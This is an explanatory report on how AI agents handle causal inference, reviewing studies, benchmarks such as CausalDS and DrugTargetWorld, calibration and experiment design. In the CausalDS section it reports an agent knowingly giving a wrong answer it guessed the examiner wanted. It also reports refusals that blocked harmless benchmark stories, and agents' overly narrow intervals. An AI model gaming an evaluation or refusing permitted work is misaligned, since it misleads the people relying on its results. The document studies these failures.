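In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) studied 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook, chosen to represent the large experiments that advertisers ran there in the United States. For each one, they ignored the control group and compared users who had seen the advertisement with eligible users who hadn't, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. They adjusted for more than 5,000 recorded features, either by matching or by double machine learning, which uses flexible models to predict both who sees the advertisement and who responds.

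The table gives the median lift, meaning the percentage by which the advertisement increased an action.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For late actions, the better method's median estimate was nearly five times the median from the experiments. Small samples can't explain this gap, since the median experiment had about 7.3 million users. Facebook's auctions favour people who its models predict will respond, and they use information that the company doesn't keep for later analysis. Gordon and colleagues therefore attribute the gap more to the data than to the method, and doubt that advertisers or their consultants could do better with less data.

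The sample is also limited to advertisers who run experiments, and other advertisers may differ. It covers a particularly difficult kind of confounding, in which software chooses who receives the treatment partly by predicting the outcome. Doctors do something similar when they give a drug to the patients most likely to benefit, but they usually record more of their reasons in the patient's file.

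### When an agent does the analysis

In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) have since tested Netflix's *oci-agent* on a problem with a known answer. They gave it data from a 1970s job-training programme, which an experiment had found to raise yearly earnings by $1,794, but replaced the experiment's control group with people from one of two general surveys. These people were so different from the trainees that a plain comparison made training appear to lower earnings by $15,205 with one survey and $8,498 with the other.

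Because the model could have memorized the famous $1,794 figure, the team resampled the records, renamed the columns and shifted the true effect by known amounts. When the underlying model was given the data, its estimates moved by about 80 cents for each dollar of shift, so it wasn't repeating the published answer. The full workflow had a median error of 19% with the easier survey and 52% with the harder one. Without the workflow, the same model couldn't reliably keep its error below the size of the effect, even when it could write and run its own code.

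This is a good result on one well-known problem. The disguise hid the number, but economists have argued over this dataset since 1986, and the workflow's rules probably reflect what they learned from it. In 19 of 20 runs on the harder survey, the workflow's own critic also did not certify the estimate.

Agents can go wrong before confounding matters. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had agents select patients for trial emulations from synthetic hospital databases, the largest with 1,024 tables. On that database, an adapted version of an existing agent system produced code that ran in 41 of 48 attempts, but only one attempt selected the right groups of patients. Some of its errors came from linking patients' records wrongly. The team's own system, which supplies written local procedures as the agent needs them, succeeded in 44 of 48 attempts. The comparison wasn't neutral,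 because Li and colleagues built this system and adapted the ones it was tested against. Still, it suggests that the trial comparisons made by human teams may overstate how well an agent new to a hospital's data would do.

### Measuring the bias and allowing for it

An analyst can estimate a method's bias by trying it on questions with known answers. Epidemiologists use negative controls, which are pairs of variables with no causal effect between them, much as Netflix uses placebo outcomes. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes a study that compared two blood thinners and used ingrown nails as a control, since neither drug should cause them.

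Empirical calibration, a method that Schuemie and colleagues introduced, uses many such controls at once. Suppose an agent estimates that a drug multiplies the risk of stroke by 1.35. On a log scale this is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.10, so the test statistic is 3.0 and the p-value is 0.003. The agent then runs the same analysis on 50 drugs known not to affect strokes. Without bias, their log estimates would scatter around zero by no more than chance. Instead they average 0.10, and they vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 beyond what chance explains. The calibrated test treats the bias in the new estimate as one more draw from this distribution:

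z = (0.30 − 0.10) / √(0.15² + 0.10²) = 1.11, which gives p = 0.27.

With a hundred times as many records and the same estimate, the standard error would fall to 0.01 and the ordinary statistic would rise to 30, but the calibrated statistic would rise only to 1.33, with a p-value of 0.18. However many records the agent collects, the estimated risk ratio would have to be above 1.48 or below 0.82 to reach significance under this method.

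The agent gets a limit on false alarms that holds on average across many similar questions. Suppose the drug has no effect, and its estimate is a random draw from the same population as the estimates for the 50 controls. Each of the 51 estimates is then equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the drug's estimate exceeds all the others is 1 in 51, or about 2%. This holds at any sample size and doesn't require faithfulness or a complete list of confounders. It is consistent with the 2003 theorem because the method could still give a false alarm every time for one drug with an unusual bias. The guarantee covers only false alarms. Correcting a confidence interval requires positive controls, whose true effects the analyst knows.

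How well calibration corrects for bias depends on how closely the controls resemble the new question. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* examined whether a class of antibiotics damages the body's main artery, and calibrated its p-values on 38 drugs with no such effect, including vitamin C and the acne treatment benzoyl peroxide. Doctors prescribe the antibiotics for infections, and if an infection itself harms the artery, comparisons with an acne treatment won't reveal that bias. The study also looked at other common antibiotics and feverish illness, which helps address this problem. An analyst can also keep the drug the same and vary the outcome, as *Evaluation of disability in patients exposed to fluoroquinolones* did with 45 conditions.

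RCT-DUPLICATE shows that one or two controls can reveal little about whether a claims study will match its trial. Its 35 control outcomes came out as expected 83% of the time, but five of the six failures were in claims studies that agreed well with their trials. The claims study emulating SAVOR-TIMI passed its control but did not match the trial result. Dozens of controls give a better picture of the spread of control estimates, and *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* describes how analysts can check candidate controls against reports of side effects. An agent could assemble such a list quickly. Whoever runs the study should finalize the list before seeing the main result, because dropping the controls with the most extreme estimates narrows the spread and makes the p-value smaller.

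Trials can also serve as controls. Habibdoust and Song (2026), in *TrialCalibre*, propose a team of agents that would reproduce a known trial from records, then use the discrepancy to correct an estimate for a new use. Phylo's *Scaling Agentic Clinical Trial Emulation Using Real-World EHR Data at Mount Sinai* (2026) describes an agent that did something similar with five trials of blood thinners. The newer drugs consistently looked less beneficial in the hospital's records than in the trials. After correction, the model's 95% intervals included all four trial results that the team held back, one at a time. This is weak evidence, because intervals that contained the trial result only 60% of the time would include all four about one time in eight. Phylo, which sells the agent, attributes the discrepancy partly to good warfarin care at the hospital, but confounding could also produce it.

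### Where each view fits

The geometric objection to strong faithfulness is strongest when an agent searches dozens of variables with many paths between them. A threshold is easier to defend when there are few variables, strong effects and a sparse graph. Regulated systems are also a problem for the third view, because its methods can produce the wrong graph. To analyze those systems, an analyst needs to know that a controller exists and what it holds steady, which is the kind of knowledge the fourth view relies on.

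The drug comparisons also favour the fourth view, within limits. Pharmacologists who chose suitable questions and copied a trial's design usually came close to its result, but errors of 20% were common enough that a hazard ratio of 0.9 from claims data is weak evidence by itself. For effects that small, bounds or a calibrated interval would better reflect the uncertainty. On Facebook, estimates were still heavily biased even with 5,000 features and millions of users, so an agent with ordinary advertising logs has good reason to take the first view and report a range.

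Calibration lies between the first and fourth views. It widens the uncertainty to match the errors an analysis has actually made, but someone has to know enough about the subject, such as drugs or advertisements, to choose controls that share the new question's likely biases.

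## Whether agents notice that the data cannot answer, and how they should say so

Bounds, thresholds and calibrated intervals are useful only to an agent that recognises when it needs them. This ability is hard to test on real data because nobody can look up whether an unrecorded confounder exists. The alternative is to generate data from an invented world, where the tester decides which confounders exist.

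### An exam with unanswerable questions

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) built a test of this kind in *CausalDS*. A program generates a causal graph and a set of equations, which the agents never see. A language model names the variables after things in a real subject and writes a story about how they affect one another, and a further check compares the story with the graph. The program then uses the equations to generate a table of records, leaving out the variables the story describes as unobserved. In many tables, it also replaces some of the other variables with several noisy measurements of each, and gives their true values for only a small share of the rows.

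Because the equations are known, every causal effect is known too, and a standard algorithm can check whether the graph identifies it. If the graph doesn't identify the effect, the agent earns points only by abstaining.

In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability, which nobody recorded, affects both irrigation and erosion. The agent has to list the variables it must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion, or say that the data cannot identify this effect. The correct answer is that the data cannot identify it.

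The subsidy is an instrument, like the caseworkers in the training example, so it gives at most the average effect on the people whose choice it changes. An agent that treats this as the effect on everyone makes the mistake the question tests for.

Twelve agents took each of two exams three times. Five ran on closed models and seven on open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. The "realistic" exam has 100 questions, 16 of them unanswerable, in a mix that roughly follows published causal studies. The hard exam has 200 questions, 56 of them unanswerable, and much noisier measurements.

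### Good at reading graphs, worse at stopping

When the realistic exam asked the twelve agents to draw the graph a story described, they got it exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts. They differed much more in judging whether the graph identified an effect. The table shows results for seven of the agents, and its first column covers questions with a fixed answer, such as yes or no.

| Agent | Right when it answered an answerable question (realistic) | Abstained on unanswerable questions (realistic) | Abstained on unanswerable questions (hard) |
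|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 77% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 60% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 52% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 50% | 90% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96% | 46% | 76% |

On the realistic exam, several agents that got nearly every answerable question right abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra was the clear exception. It had the highest overall pass rate, which combines fixed answers and abstentions, on both the realistic exam (96.1%) and the hard one (90.4%).

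Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6% of the realistic exam and 85.4% of the hard one, but the two scores aren't really comparable. The realistic score probably understates its reasoning, because safety filters blocked some of the stories and the graders counted each refusal as a failure. Refusals may also account for some of its missed abstentions on that exam. For the hard exam, the team first removed 67 of the 686 candidate stories because they had triggered a refusal.

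Leban and colleagues also found that 59% of the wrong answers that came from faulty reasoning (796 cases) claimed an identification that the graph doesn't support. Of these, 502 were in stories built around an instrument, and most of the others were in larger graphs that contained something similar.

Another 19% were the opposite mistake, abstaining on an answerable question. This happened mostly with *front-door* graphs, where there is a hidden confounder but the effect can still be calculated using a recorded intermediate step. Suppose a course helps people find work only by giving them a certificate, which some people earn elsewhere. Motivation affects who takes the course and who finds work, but it affects who gets the certificate only through the course. If the course raises the chance of a certificate by 60 percentage points, and certificate holders are 15 percentage points more likely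 to be in work both among those who took the course and among those who didn't, the course raises employment by 0.6 × 15 = 9 percentage points. This calculation doesn't require data on motivation, so an agent that abstains whenever a story mentions a hidden confounder will wrongly abstain here.

The logs for the irrigation question show that agents don't always make the mistake out of ignorance. Kimi K2.6 worked out that an instrument may not identify the effect on everyone, but gave the wrong answer anyway because it guessed that the examiner wanted it. "The problem might not be that nuanced," it wrote. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the relationships were linear, which would have justified the estimate, but nothing in the story supports that assumption. Gemini 3.1 Pro began with the same wrong answer, then noticed that the story describes a threshold rather than a straight line and changed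 its answer.

In 61% of the reasoning failures by the eight leading agents, the error was already in the first plan the agent stated. It therefore seems sensible to ask the agent, as a separate step, whether the data can identify the effect, and to have someone check its answer before it runs any code. This would also save money. On the hard exam, agents used a median of 116,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) when they answered an unanswerable question, compared with 26,000 when they correctly abstained, because they ran a whole analysis to estimate something the data couldn't give.

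Repeating or rewording a question can also reveal doubt. An answer that changes with the wording is a poor basis for a causal claim in either direction. The realistic exam had five unanswerable questions that asked directly about identification. Qwen 3.6 abstained at least once in three attempts on all five, but all three times on only one. In a smaller experiment, the team told four different stories about the same graph and numbers. On one answerable problem, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 both abstained on the same two stories and attempted an estimate on the other two.

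### Intervals that are too short

The agents were worst at stating the uncertainty of effects they *could* estimate. Of 2,231 intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time, only 39% did. In nearly three quarters of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow. The median interval in this group would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true effect.

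Noisy measurement explains much of this. When the table recorded every variable directly, 79% of the intervals contained the true effect, compared with 29% under the noisiest measurements. Most agents used a textbook formula or a bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the records. Either method can give an interval that is too narrow if it treats reconstructed values as exact measurements. GLM 5.3 did best, but its too-narrow intervals would still have needed to be 1.8 times as wide. Those from GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 would have needed to be between six and eight times as wide.

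These failures don't involve an unknowable hidden confounder, so an agent's user could measure them on invented data and widen the agent's later intervals accordingly, much as empirical calibration does with negative controls. The correction would hold only for data that resembled the test data.

### What the exam leaves out

CausalDS makes hidden confounders much easier to notice than they are in practice. The story describes soil permeability, including what it affects and the fact that nobody recorded it, whereas a real table of farms would just lack the column. An agent that abstains perfectly when told about a hidden confounder might still fail to suspect one, so GPT-6 Astra's scores are probably an upper limit on how well it would do with an unfamiliar hospital file.

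The exam also tests only part of the problem that the 2003 theorem describes. Its unanswerable questions would remain unanswerable even with unlimited data, and it never requires an agent to abstain because of near-cancellation.

An agent that answers an unanswerable question with valid bounds gets no credit, because the graders treat this as a failure to abstain. An agent that carefully followed the first view would therefore score badly on abstention. Leban and colleagues acknowledge that this score measures whether an agent adopts their standard of identification, not whether its analysis is defensible.

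### How scoring teaches agents to guess

Kimi's guess about the examiner makes sense for a system that has learned from tests. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making confident false statements partly because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than one with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know" when unsure.

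Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −*c* and an abstention scores *a*. An agent that has a probability *p* of being right expects p − c(1 − p) points from answering. That is more than *a* only if

p > (a + c)/(1 + c).

The table applies this to an agent that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Scoring rule | Wrong answer | Abstention | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% | Better choice |
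|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| Equal penalty | −1 | 0 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| Costly errors | −4 | 0.5 | 90% | −1.0 | Abstain |

When only accuracy is scored, any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point, and adds that training can make the problem worse when the reward favours confident, detailed answers or when another language model grades the answers.

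The score for abstaining can also be too high. If *a* is 1, answering never scores higher than abstaining, and an agent that always abstains gets full marks. The 2003 theorem avoids the same problem by requiring a test to be nontrivial.

CausalDS avoids both extremes by giving a point for abstaining only when the question is unanswerable. Even so, it doesn't reward much caution. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 45% chance that a yes-or-no question is unanswerable, and would be right 90% of the time if it were answerable. Answering earns 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495 points on average, and abstaining earns 0.45, so the agent should answer. That is reasonable in an exam, but less so for someone who may approve a drug on the strength of the answer. (DrugTargetWorld, a benchmark in the next section, gives credit for pairs that an agent leaves unresolved.)

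A penalty works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of each answer but right only 39% of the time, as with the intervals above. Under the costly-errors rule, it would keep answering because 95% is above the 90% threshold, and it would lose an average of about two points per answer.

CausalDS scores a 95% interval by adding its width to 40 times the distance by which it misses the true effect, and lower scores are better. If the true effect is 10 points, an interval from 4 to 8 scores 4 + 40 × 2 = 84, while an interval from 2 to 14 contains the true effect and scores 12, its width. An agent gets the best average score by reporting the interval it believes.

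Most causal benchmarks don't score uncertainty this way. CauSciBench (Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives agents problems drawn from research papers, textbooks and invented data. According to Leban and colleagues, it scores the choice of method and the error in the estimated effect. It also asks for standard errors but doesn't score them. *InterveneBench* (2026) adds that CauSciBench supplies the data in advance and doesn't test whether agents can state assumptions or interpret results critically.

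Kalai and colleagues think the remedy is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few specialised honesty tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. This seems right for causal questions too, though deciding whether to abstain is harder there than for a question about somebody's birthday, because the agent has to recognise which kind of uncertainty it faces.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

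The training file shows all three kinds. Suppose it covers 10,000 clients, half of whom took the course.

More records would reduce only the *sampling error*. The 20-point difference in employment between the two groups has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, which would shrink to 0.2 with a million clients.

A larger file does not remove *dependence on an assumption*. If the people who took the course and those who didn't had equal prospects, the effect is 20 points. If those who took it had better prospects, the effect could be smaller or zero. Talking to the people who ran the course might show which is true.

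An effect is *non-identified* when the analyst can't defend an assumption strong enough to give a single answer. Without any assumption about who signed up, the effect could be anywhere from −40 to +60 points. Only a different kind of evidence, such as an experiment, can narrow that range.

The last two are closely related, because whether the data identify an effect always depends on what the analyst assumes. Separating them is still useful, because in one case there is a specific claim someone can check, while in the other there is no claim worth relying on yet.

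A single probability hides all this. Suppose three agents each report a 70% chance that the course helps.

- The first has a randomised pilot with 200 people in each group, whose result slightly favours the course. A pilot a hundred times as large would probably move its answer close to 0% or 100%.
- The second has the file of 10,000 clients. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the two groups had equal prospects, and that otherwise the course does nothing. With a million clients it would still say 70%, but one phone call might change its mind.
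- The third has the same file and no view about who signed up. Its 70% comes from a general impression that training courses tend to work, and the file has hardly affected it.

Someone who had to decide without learning more might reasonably treat the three reports alike. But there is usually time to learn more first, and one agent needs a larger pilot, another a phone call and the third an experiment. An official who saw only "70%" might pay for another million records, which would help none of them.

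### A model report

A useful report therefore needs a separate place for each kind of uncertainty. Here is what an agent could write about the training file.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Answer | This file does not show whether the course helps people find work. |
| Association | A year later, 60% of the 5,000 clients who took the course were in work, compared with 40% of the 5,000 who did not. The difference is 20 percentage points (95% interval: 18 to 22). |
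| Bounds | Without assumptions about who took the course, its average effect is between −41 and +61 points, allowing for sampling error. |
| Assumption | The effect would be about 20 points if the two groups had equal prospects, both with the course and without it. Nothing in the file can confirm this. |
| Rival explanations | Motivated people may have signed up more often. A trait that was 2.4 times as common among those who took the course, and made people 2.4 times as likely to find work, could explain the whole difference. Some clients may have had a job offer before they enrolled. Caseworkers who recommended the course may also have helped in other ways. |
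| Experiment | Offer places by lottery to 1,000 of 2,000 applicants, and give both groups the same other help. If 80% of the winners attend and the course adds 20 points, the winners should end up about 16 points ahead. If it does nothing, the groups should usually be within 5 points of each other. |

The association is a finding in its own right, so it is reported with its interval. Someone who only wants to predict which clients will be in work next year can use it without settling the causal question. The rival explanations are specific enough to investigate. For example, enrolment dates might show whether the job offers came before the clients enrolled. The last row gives, in advance, the result that would count against the course.

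The agent should also attach the record of its choices that earlier sections recommended, including how many analyses it ran. That record can go in an appendix, but the first row should stay in the main text.

### Existing standards, and what happens to caveats

Epidemiologists have a checklist, STROBE, for reporting observational studies. Its items include the study design, the handling of confounders and a discussion of likely biases. Researchers often fill it in after finishing the work. *Agentic T-STROBE* (Xue, 2026) turns the items into requirements that an agent must meet while it designs the study.

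The resulting protocols scored 98.3% for completeness, compared with 68.3% for 300 published studies. Scores stayed above 97% with four language models, while people working with AI without these constraints scored 63.1%. So the constraints seem to affect completeness more than the choice of model does.

This is a good way to keep an agent from leaving things out. But a system built around a checklist ought to score well on completeness, and a complete report can still draw a false conclusion. A study could describe perfectly how it adjusted for age and income and still fail to account for motivation. Xue says that the framework doesn't replace scientific judgment. The model report would add the bounds and the experiment that would separate the rival explanations, neither of which STROBE requires. A system could easily combine the two approaches by not letting an agent write a causal sentence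 until it has filled in the rows on assumptions and rival explanations.

However, readers may never see those rows. Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* describes how Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues used language models to examine almost 200,000 social science articles. They found causal language in 46% of the articles they reviewed, although the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured people at a single point in time. The problem had grown substantially over two decades.

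How much language models overstate causal claims depends a good deal on their instructions. They often made overstatement worse when asked to simplify a study or explain its practical implications, but some prompts produced summaries with fewer causal overstatements than the original abstracts.

An agent should assume that another model will shorten its report. A caveat in a separate paragraph is easy to lose, so the agent should put it in the same sentence as the finding: "People who took the course were more often in work, but this file does not show whether the course was the reason." The agent can also test its wording by asking a different model for a one-sentence summary and checking whether the summary makes a causal claim.

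### If every report hedges, who will listen?

A manager who receives forty reports a month, each warning that correlation isn't causation, will soon stop reading the warning. That might even be reasonable, since a warning on every report doesn't help the manager tell sound findings from doubtful ones. Always hedging also makes it easy for an agent to avoid blame.

An agent's caveats should vary with the evidence. It should say plainly that a change caused a difference when reporting a well-run randomised experiment, and that a pattern exists when reporting one found in the records. If it uses "this file does not show" only where that applies, the phrase will tell readers something. Claude Opus 4.8 is far from the best at this, but on the hard exam it abstained about 44 times per run and was right to do so about 36 times. An abstention from it is therefore worth taking seriously, though it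 also answered about 20 unanswerable questions per run.

A caveat should also help the reader decide what to do next. A manager who reads that "some clients may have had a job offer before they enrolled" can ask for the offer and enrollment dates, whereas "unmeasured confounding may be present" applies to almost any passive study and suggests no action.

If an agent finds a long list of associations, such as 4,000 in a health file, attaching a caveat to each would be useless. The agent should say once that none of them is a causal finding, then pick out the few worth testing in an experiment and explain why it chose them.

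Some managers will still prefer the agent that says "the course adds 20 points", and a company that sells agents may be tempted to supply it. Better wording can't fully solve that. One practical defence is to record each agent's causal claims and compare them with the results of later experiments, so buyers can see how often the confident agent was wrong.

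## What experimental access adds

The model report on the training course recommended a lottery for places because no further analysis of the same file could show whether the course helps. A lottery can, because it changes how people get into the course. In the smoking example, a path through the hidden causes Z completely hid the effect of cigarettes on disease. If a researcher could set everyone's cigarette use by lottery, Z would no longer influence it, so the path through Z would contribute nothing and the remaining association would equal the effect.

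In a causal graph, randomising a variable deletes every arrow into it, including arrows from causes that nobody has thought of.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover experiments

The proof of the 2003 theorem relies on worlds that an agent can't reliably tell apart using passive data, such as the two hospitals with matching files. Suppose each hospital now tosses a coin to decide who gets the drug.

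| | Drug works | Drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Passive file: treated patients who recover | 50% | 50% |
| Passive file: untreated patients who recover | 50% | 50% |
| Coin toss: treated patients who recover | 62.5% | 50% |
| Coin toss: untreated patients who recover | 41.7% | 50% |

In the first hospital, the coin toss spreads the severely ill patients about evenly between the two groups, so the drug's 21-point benefit becomes visible. With about 90 patients per group, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

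The same holds for any pair of worlds. Let θ be the true effect on a yes-or-no outcome, and D the observed difference between two randomised groups of *m* people each. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality,

P(|D − θ| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−mt²).

Suppose the analyst reports "effect" if D is more than δ/2 from zero, and "no effect" otherwise. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most 2e^(−mδ²/4), whether the true effect is zero or at least δ. For δ = 10 percentage points, 1,476 people per group bring this bound below 5%. The bound depends only on the group size m and δ, so it is the same in every possible world, as uniform consistency requires. It doesn't rely on faithfulness or a list of confounders.

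Researchers usually plan with a less cautious formula, which gives a 5% test an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between rates p₁ and p₂:

m ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ².

To detect a difference between rates of 45% and 55% with 80% power at the two-sided 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 390 people per group. With rates still centered on 50%, a five-point difference requires about 1,570 per group and a one-point difference about 39,000.

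### How many experiments settle everything

An analyst who wants the whole causal graph needs more than one experiment. Randomising X shows which variables X affects, but it also stops other variables from affecting X. If X and Y are unrelated in the experiment, Y may still affect X outside it. The experiment also doesn't separate direct effects from indirect ones. In the health app example, coffee directly raises mood by 0.32 but also reduces sleep, which lowers mood, so an experiment on coffee alone would show only the total effect of 0.02.

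An experimenter could isolate the direct effect by changing coffee while holding every other variable fixed, but this quickly becomes impractical because each combination of fixed values may need its own experiment. In *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) calculate that ten genes with three levels of activity each could take 295,245 experiments. They prove that N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables (if N is more than two) when each experiment randomises a single variable and a procedure such as PC searches for links among the rest. In the worst case, no strategy that randomises one variable at a time needs fewer, even if the experimenter chooses each experiment after seeing the earlier results.

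*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2005) allows one experiment to randomise many variables at once, each independently. The number of experiments needed for N variables is then log₂N + 1, rounded down.

| Variables | Experiments, one variable at a time | Experiments, several at once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 20 | 19 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |

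Three experiments and one round of passive observation are enough to find the causal links among eight variables. The variables can be numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, as 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them but not the other. But all three experiments randomise variable 111, so none can show what affects it. The analyst finds the remaining links in the fourth round, by observing without randomising anything.

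These counts assume that there are no hidden confounders, feedback loops or selection of cases, that faithfulness holds, and that the experimenter can randomise every variable. They also assume that each experiment reveals every independence without error. The bounds are combinatorial, not statistical, so they don't include how many people or cells each experiment would need.

Hidden confounders make the problem harder, because passive observation no longer reliably shows which variables are directly linked. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N experiments on single variables would still be enough, or 2log₂N experiments on groups of variables. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) also gives N as the number needed with hidden confounders. The conjecture about groups seems too optimistic for direct links. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) proves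 that the number of experiments must grow in proportion to N if the analyst can't rule out hidden causes, even when there are none. Finding which variables affect which, directly or indirectly, takes only about 2log₂N experiments, or about 20 for a thousand variables.

Hou, Park and Li (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*, also allow for selection, as when some cells die before anyone measures them. If each experiment intervenes on only one variable, the analyst may then have to intervene on all N variables to determine a graph that summarises the direct and hidden links among them. Their procedure needs at most 2.5N² statistical tests, or 250 for ten genes, while the number needed by many older search methods can grow exponentially with N.

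### What a test is worth

Few budgets cover every possible experiment, so an agent has to decide which ones are worth running. Suppose a treatment will either gain 100 or lose 60, with equal probability. Treating now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 on average. If the agent runs a perfect test first, it treats only when the treatment works, which is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 on average. The test is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30. If it costs more than that, the agent should treat without testing.

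In general, the value of a study before its cost is

E[best expected payoff after seeing the result] − best expected payoff now.

*Value of Information* (2017) explains that the expected value of perfect information is an upper limit on the expected gain from any study. Before costs, that gain can't be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the findings. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) calls this second result well known.

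Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the test gives the right answer with probability *a*, whether or not the treatment works, it is worth 80*a* − 50 or zero, whichever is larger.

| Test is right | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 30 |
| 90% | 22 |
| 75% | 10 |
| 62.5% | 0 |

At an accuracy of 62.5% or below, a bad result wouldn't stop the agent from treating, so the test can't change the decision. If confounding made a passive study give the wrong answer a quarter of the time, however many records the analyst had, the study could never be worth more than 10. The value of a randomised experiment would approach 30 as its sample grew.

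Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies*, compare randomised trials with passive data in models of medical decisions. They simulate a randomised trial, then remove people so that the treated and untreated groups differ in some trait, such as age. Even after the analysis adjusts for that trait, the passive data are worth less than the trial data, and the loss grows with the confounding. The method also calculates how many more passive records would make up for the loss. More records can do this because the analyst has recorded the trait and can adjust for it. If the trait were hidden, they would mostly repeat the same bias.

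The value of a test also depends on what the agent already believes. If the agent were 95% sure that the treatment works, treating now would be worth 92 and running a perfect test first would be worth 95. The same test would then add 3 instead of 30. An agent that spends its budget confirming its favourite hypothesis will therefore usually learn little that it can use.

### Using passive data to choose

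Passive data can show which experiment would be most informative. Suppose a search procedure has narrowed the possible graphs to X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z. If there are no hidden common causes, randomising Y is enough to tell them apart. Only Z responds in the first graph, only X responds in the second, and both respond in the third. Randomising X is a worse choice, because if nothing responds, the last two graphs both remain possible.

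An agent can also use passive data to screen a long list of candidate causes before running experiments. Suppose ten of 1,000 variables affect an outcome, and each experiment needs 780 people. Testing every variable would take 780,000 people. If the 50 variables most strongly associated with the outcome include eight of the ten causes, the agent could find those eight by testing only the 50, which would take 39,000 people. If a variable makes the list only because of confounding, the agent wastes one experiment, which is much less harmful than reporting a false causal claim.

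The two causes that didn't make the list are harder to find, but their effects aren't necessarily small. The hospital's drug would come last in such a ranking, although it raises recovery by 21 points. So it makes sense to reserve part of the budget for candidates that there are other reasons to suspect, especially in systems that include a thermostat or a doctor who adjusts the dose.

Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013) point out in *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery* that knowing when a set of experiments would identify a graph doesn't directly provide a way to choose the best set. Researchers now give that choice to agents in simulated worlds, where the right answer is known.

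### Which experiments agents choose

*DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 20 simulated biobanks. Each contains genetic data, heart scans, health records and measurements of 2,941 blood proteins for 54,000 simulated people. In 19 of the biobanks, two to six of the proteins drive a heart disease. The agent has to find them and say whether a drug should raise or lower each one. The proteins have code names, so the agent can't rely on published research.

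Nine agents each worked in every world with budgets of $0, $450,000 and $2 million, for a total of 540 episodes. An agent could pay $150,000 to alter a protein in cells and see the immediate effect. It could also pay $400,000 for a knockdown, which suppresses the protein in a living organism and shows the effect over five years. Knocking down every protein would have cost about $1.2 billion, so the agents had to choose which ones to knock down.

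The two best agents, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, found 64% of the true drivers on average but scored 40 and 35 out of 100 overall. They lost points partly because they rarely rejected harmless proteins for the right reason.

Some worlds pair a driver with a harmless protein, and agents can't tell which is which from the passive data. In six worlds, one genetic variant changes both proteins, so using it as an instrument implicates both. The two best agents had 24 chances to test the driver in such a pair and took 14 of them. In 15 worlds, one driver acts mainly over several years, and a harmless protein tracks the later disease. None of the 413 experiments that the agents ran tested either protein in these delayed-effect pairs.

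The scoring makes it safe for an agent to admit that it can't separate a pair. Naming the driver earns 25 points if the agent has tested that protein and otherwise nothing, while declaring the pair unresolved earns up to 17.5. Even if an untested guess could earn the full 25, a coin toss between the two proteins would average only 12.5, so abstaining would still be better. CausalDS rewards abstention only on questions the data can never answer, but this rule also rewards it on questions the agent could settle by buying an experiment. However, the experiment adds at most 7.5 points to this part of the score, so the agent has little incentive to buy one.

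*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The agent has about 25 controls and can run 15 experiments, each on 400 units. It must then recommend a repair and explain the cause of the drop. Each system has one of nine structures that would mislead someone who relied on correlations. The table shows how often GPT-6 Astra, the best of 12 models, found a repair that recovered at least 90% of the possible improvement.

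| What misleads | What the repair requires | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| A confounded signal looks like the cause | Change a setting further upstream | 61% |
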